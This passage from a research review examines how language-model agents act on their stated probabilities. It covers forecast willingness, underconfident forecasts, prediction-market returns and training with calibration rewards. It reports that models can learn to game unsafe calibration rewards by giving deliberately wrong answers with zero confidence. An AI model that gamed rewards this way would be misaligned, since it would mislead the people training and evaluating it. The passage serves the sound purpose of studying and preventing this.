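In these examples, the agents at least follow their own probabilities. The share-price forecasts reported by Aggarwal, which were mostly in the wrong direction, came from an experiment on what makes a model willing to give a forecast at all. Each of 12 models played an analyst's assistant, and a client asked whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The model could give its best probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict this. The price rose in half of the 40 cases.

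| What the model saw | Share of cases in which it gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| The same panel for a different company | 3.5% |

Over the same steps, the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

In a further test on cryptocurrencies, the models forecast more often with a full panel than with a short one, even when the full panel's figures were wrong. They gave a forecast in 24.5% of cases with the short panel, 37.6% with the full one, and 36.8% when Aggarwal replaced every figure on the full panel with one from another date. The models could read the panels, since they correctly answered 99.9% of questions about what the panels showed.

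Aggarwal concludes that the models' beliefs stayed the same while their actions changed. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. One independent researcher did the study, and it counts any forecast as a commitment, even one of exactly 50%. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Most of the commitments were therefore forecasts less than 15 points from 50%, which are reasonable to give a client when an event is about as likely as not. The prompt also set no gains or losses, so it is hard to judge how bad it was to answer.

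The comparison of beliefs is also limited because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer. The 4.7 points come from about 30 replies and the 7.7 points from more than 250, and we don't know what the models that declined believed. In a smaller run, models also reported how much of a predictive edge they thought they had, including in many cases where they didn't answer. By that measure, belief changed considerably as the panel grew from no indicators to seven. The reported edge rose from 2.0 to 14.1, while the share of forecasts rose from 0% to 50%.

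The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. In the cryptocurrency test, three models gave a forecast nearly every time and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced unreadable replies. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect.

Another result is better evidence that the models had a judgment they weren't using. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question as predictable or not before choosing, the rate at which they gave a forecast with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. They called the question unpredictable 90% of the time, and then gave a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. An instruction of the same length to be thorough lowered the rate only to 47.6%. As in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models acted in line with a judgment they had just written down.

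An evaluator who looks only at stated probabilities would miss both this and the failure to abstain when penalties are high, which Wang and colleagues found. Evaluators should therefore include some questions that nobody can answer and record how often the agent acts on them.

### When the stated number contradicts the reasoning

A decision can also go wrong because the agent works out a good answer but states a different one. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes such cases from a benchmark by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Expert forecasters audited 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6.

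One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and multiplied this by 1.22, the past ratio of general election to primary turnout, to get 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the probability at 25%. More than two million people voted. Another question was whether the United Nations Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year without an American veto. The agent explained that the United States could sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan, and named a precedent, but put the probability at 8%. The Council adopted such a resolution on November 17.

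The election case is the clearest contradiction, though it is milder than it looks. An estimate of 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold, so an unreliable ratio is a good reason to give a probability not far above 50%, but not one as low as 25%. In the Security Council case, knowing how something could happen doesn't make it likely. A further example doesn't fit the pattern, because the agent's probability agreed with its reasoning and both were wrong. It gave 85% to a large fall in the Argentine peso after writing seven paragraphs for that outcome and one line about the election result that prevented it.

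Schwarz calls these cases rare, and since the auditors picked them from the agent's worst forecasts, they can't show how often the problem occurs. But they expose a limit of belief–action consistency. An agent that acts on its stated 25% passes every consistency test based on stated probabilities, but it would have done better to act on its own arithmetic. Recalibration wouldn't help, because it adjusts every 25% forecast by the same amount. An evaluator could look for such cases by showing a second model the reasoning without the final number, asking it for a probability, and reviewing the cases where its answer is far from the agent's.

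### Brier scores against returns

Prediction markets are well suited to testing whether better probabilities earn more, because the ticket price sets the threshold for betting "yes" or "no". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) gives an example in which the better forecast loses money. An event has a true probability of 0.6, and a ticket that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 0.45 and another says 0.9. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33 (lower is better). But the first forecaster bets on "no" and loses 10 cents per ticket on average, while the second bets on "yes" and gains 10 cents.

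Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, collects questions from the American prediction market Kalshi before the outcomes are known. Every model receives the same news and market prices and estimates probabilities. The researchers then simulate a $1 bet on each market, on whichever side the model's probability favours. The results cover 23 models or settings and 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport. The table shows six of the models or settings, with their ranks in brackets.

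| Model | Brier score | Money back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (1) | 0.94 ± 0.04 (6) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.188 (3) | 0.87 ± 0.04 (18) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (5) | 0.86 ± 0.05 (20) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (9) | 0.98 ± 0.09 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (15) | 0.97 ± 0.10 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (23) | 0.88 ± 0.06 (13) |

The two rankings are only weakly correlated. Over all 23 entries, the rank correlation with return is about 0.15 for Brier score and about 0.24 for ECE. With so few entries, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Among just the five models that the paper highlights, the correlation between Brier score and return is much higher, at 0.7.

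The returns are too noisy to prove that the rankings differ. The margins in the table are 95% intervals, and GPT-4o's runs from 0.87 to 1.07, which includes most of the other models' averages. A few lucky bets on unlikely outcomes can determine a model's rank. When Yang and colleagues divided each model's average gain or loss by how much its results varied, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first place to fourteenth.

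There is also reason to expect a weak relation between Brier score and profit, because the models could see the market prices. A forecaster that just repeats the price has a Brier score of 0.187, better than all but two of the entries. A model can therefore score well by staying close to the market. To profit, it has to bet where the market is wrong, and none of the models broke even on average.

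In benchmarks where models trade for themselves, they make more decisions and so have more ways to lose money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each in real money and let them trade for 57 days. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi, where they chose from a fixed list of markets. On another exchange, Polymarket, where they could search for markets and traded for only the second half of the period, they lost 1.1% on average. The benchmark tracks account values, win rates and the largest fall in value, but its listed measures don't include a Brier score, so it can't show whether the models forecast badly or traded badly.

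*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster the same and changed only the rules for trading on its forecasts. Rules for which markets to enter, how much to stake and how much risk to accept clearly improved the results, though the sample was modest. If the same probabilities can lead to different returns, a ranking of agents by returns partly reflects their trading rules.

Returns are also a slow way to compare agents. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested agents on shares and found that none had a significant alpha, which is the part of a return that exposure to the whole market doesn't explain. A simple rule that follows price trends earned more than any of the agents, and a single run of each model over a year of trading was too little to tell most of them apart. For an evaluator with limited data, the Brier score is a less relevant measure than earnings but a much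 more precise one.

### Training on the Brier score

If the stated probabilities are poor, a developer can train the model to improve them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

y − (q − y)²,

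where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary training uses y alone.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model cannot increase its expected reward by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them, even though this would get a perfect Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and report its true probability.

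A model may still fail to learn this policy. The small model that Xuan and colleagues trained with the same reward lost half its accuracy, because a model that states a confidence near zero gets almost no extra reward for a correct answer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the combined reward is safe only if the Brier term has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, an honest attempt at a question with a 0.3 chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. They also found that models can learn to exploit unsafe rewards on real sets of questions. Adding the log score to the correctness reward is also unsafe, because the log score's penalties have no limit.

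In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training alone, and with ordinary training plus a second model trained to predict whether the answer was right.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
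| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary training and second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| **Six other sets of questions** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training and second model | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration and kept accuracy about the same. However, much of the gain on HotpotQA is the kind of calibration that agent A has in the opening example. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 0.62 would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.235, which accounts for most of the fall in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is more valuable because it means the model's stated confidence separates some of its good answers from its bad ones.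 On unfamiliar questions, the ECE of 0.21 is still high for applying a threshold to that confidence.

Damani and colleagues used the improved confidence for one kind of decision, choosing among several answers the model gave to the same question. Weighting each answer by its confidence picked the right one more often than a plain majority vote. They did not test whether the model acts better when errors have serious consequences. Like training for coherence, the method rewards the stated confidence, and someone else must decide how to act on it.

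Schervish's result shows what kind of decision this reward prepares a model for. Tan and colleagues start from the scoring rule by Kalai and colleagues, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. They average the results over all thresholds t with a weight w(t), counting the model as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

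and a wrong one earns −q², which is exactly the RLCR reward. The model thus trains for all thresholds at once. A developer who expects costly errors could put more of the weight on high values of t.

### Training the decision itself

The alternative is to put the threshold in the prompt and reward the model for deciding well. An earlier attempt failed because the trained model behaved the same way at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training algorithm, which samples several replies to each question, subtracts the average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are right and earn 1 point each. If each wrong reply loses 1 point, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. If each wrong reply loses 9 points, the average is −4 and the standard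 deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the difference in penalties that the model was supposed to learn from.

Unless the rewards are scaled down, the penalties at high thresholds become so large that they dominate the training. He and colleagues therefore multiply the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and raise b from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. After this training, Qwen3-4B did adjust its behavior to the threshold in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight sets of questions.

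This is direct evidence that training can make decisions depend on the stakes, but the decisions are still not good enough. At a threshold of 0.9, the model loses 9 points for each error. On 100 questions, it would answer 51, get about 41 right and 10 wrong, and lose roughly 46 points. It would have lost about 178 if it had behaved as it does at a threshold of 0.1, so the training helps a great deal, but declining every question would have been better still. The model overestimates how many of its answers are good enough to pass the threshold.

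Training a model's decisions can also harm the calibration of its probabilities. Aggarwal fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, to decline to forecast what nobody can predict. The model never gave a forecast on the 40 share-price questions, even with the full panel, but it still answered questions that the panel could settle. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no". When a strict reply format left no room for reasoning, versions of the model trained in this way stated an average confidence of 84% on answerable questions and got 57% of them right. Developers who train either the decision or the probability need to test both afterwards.
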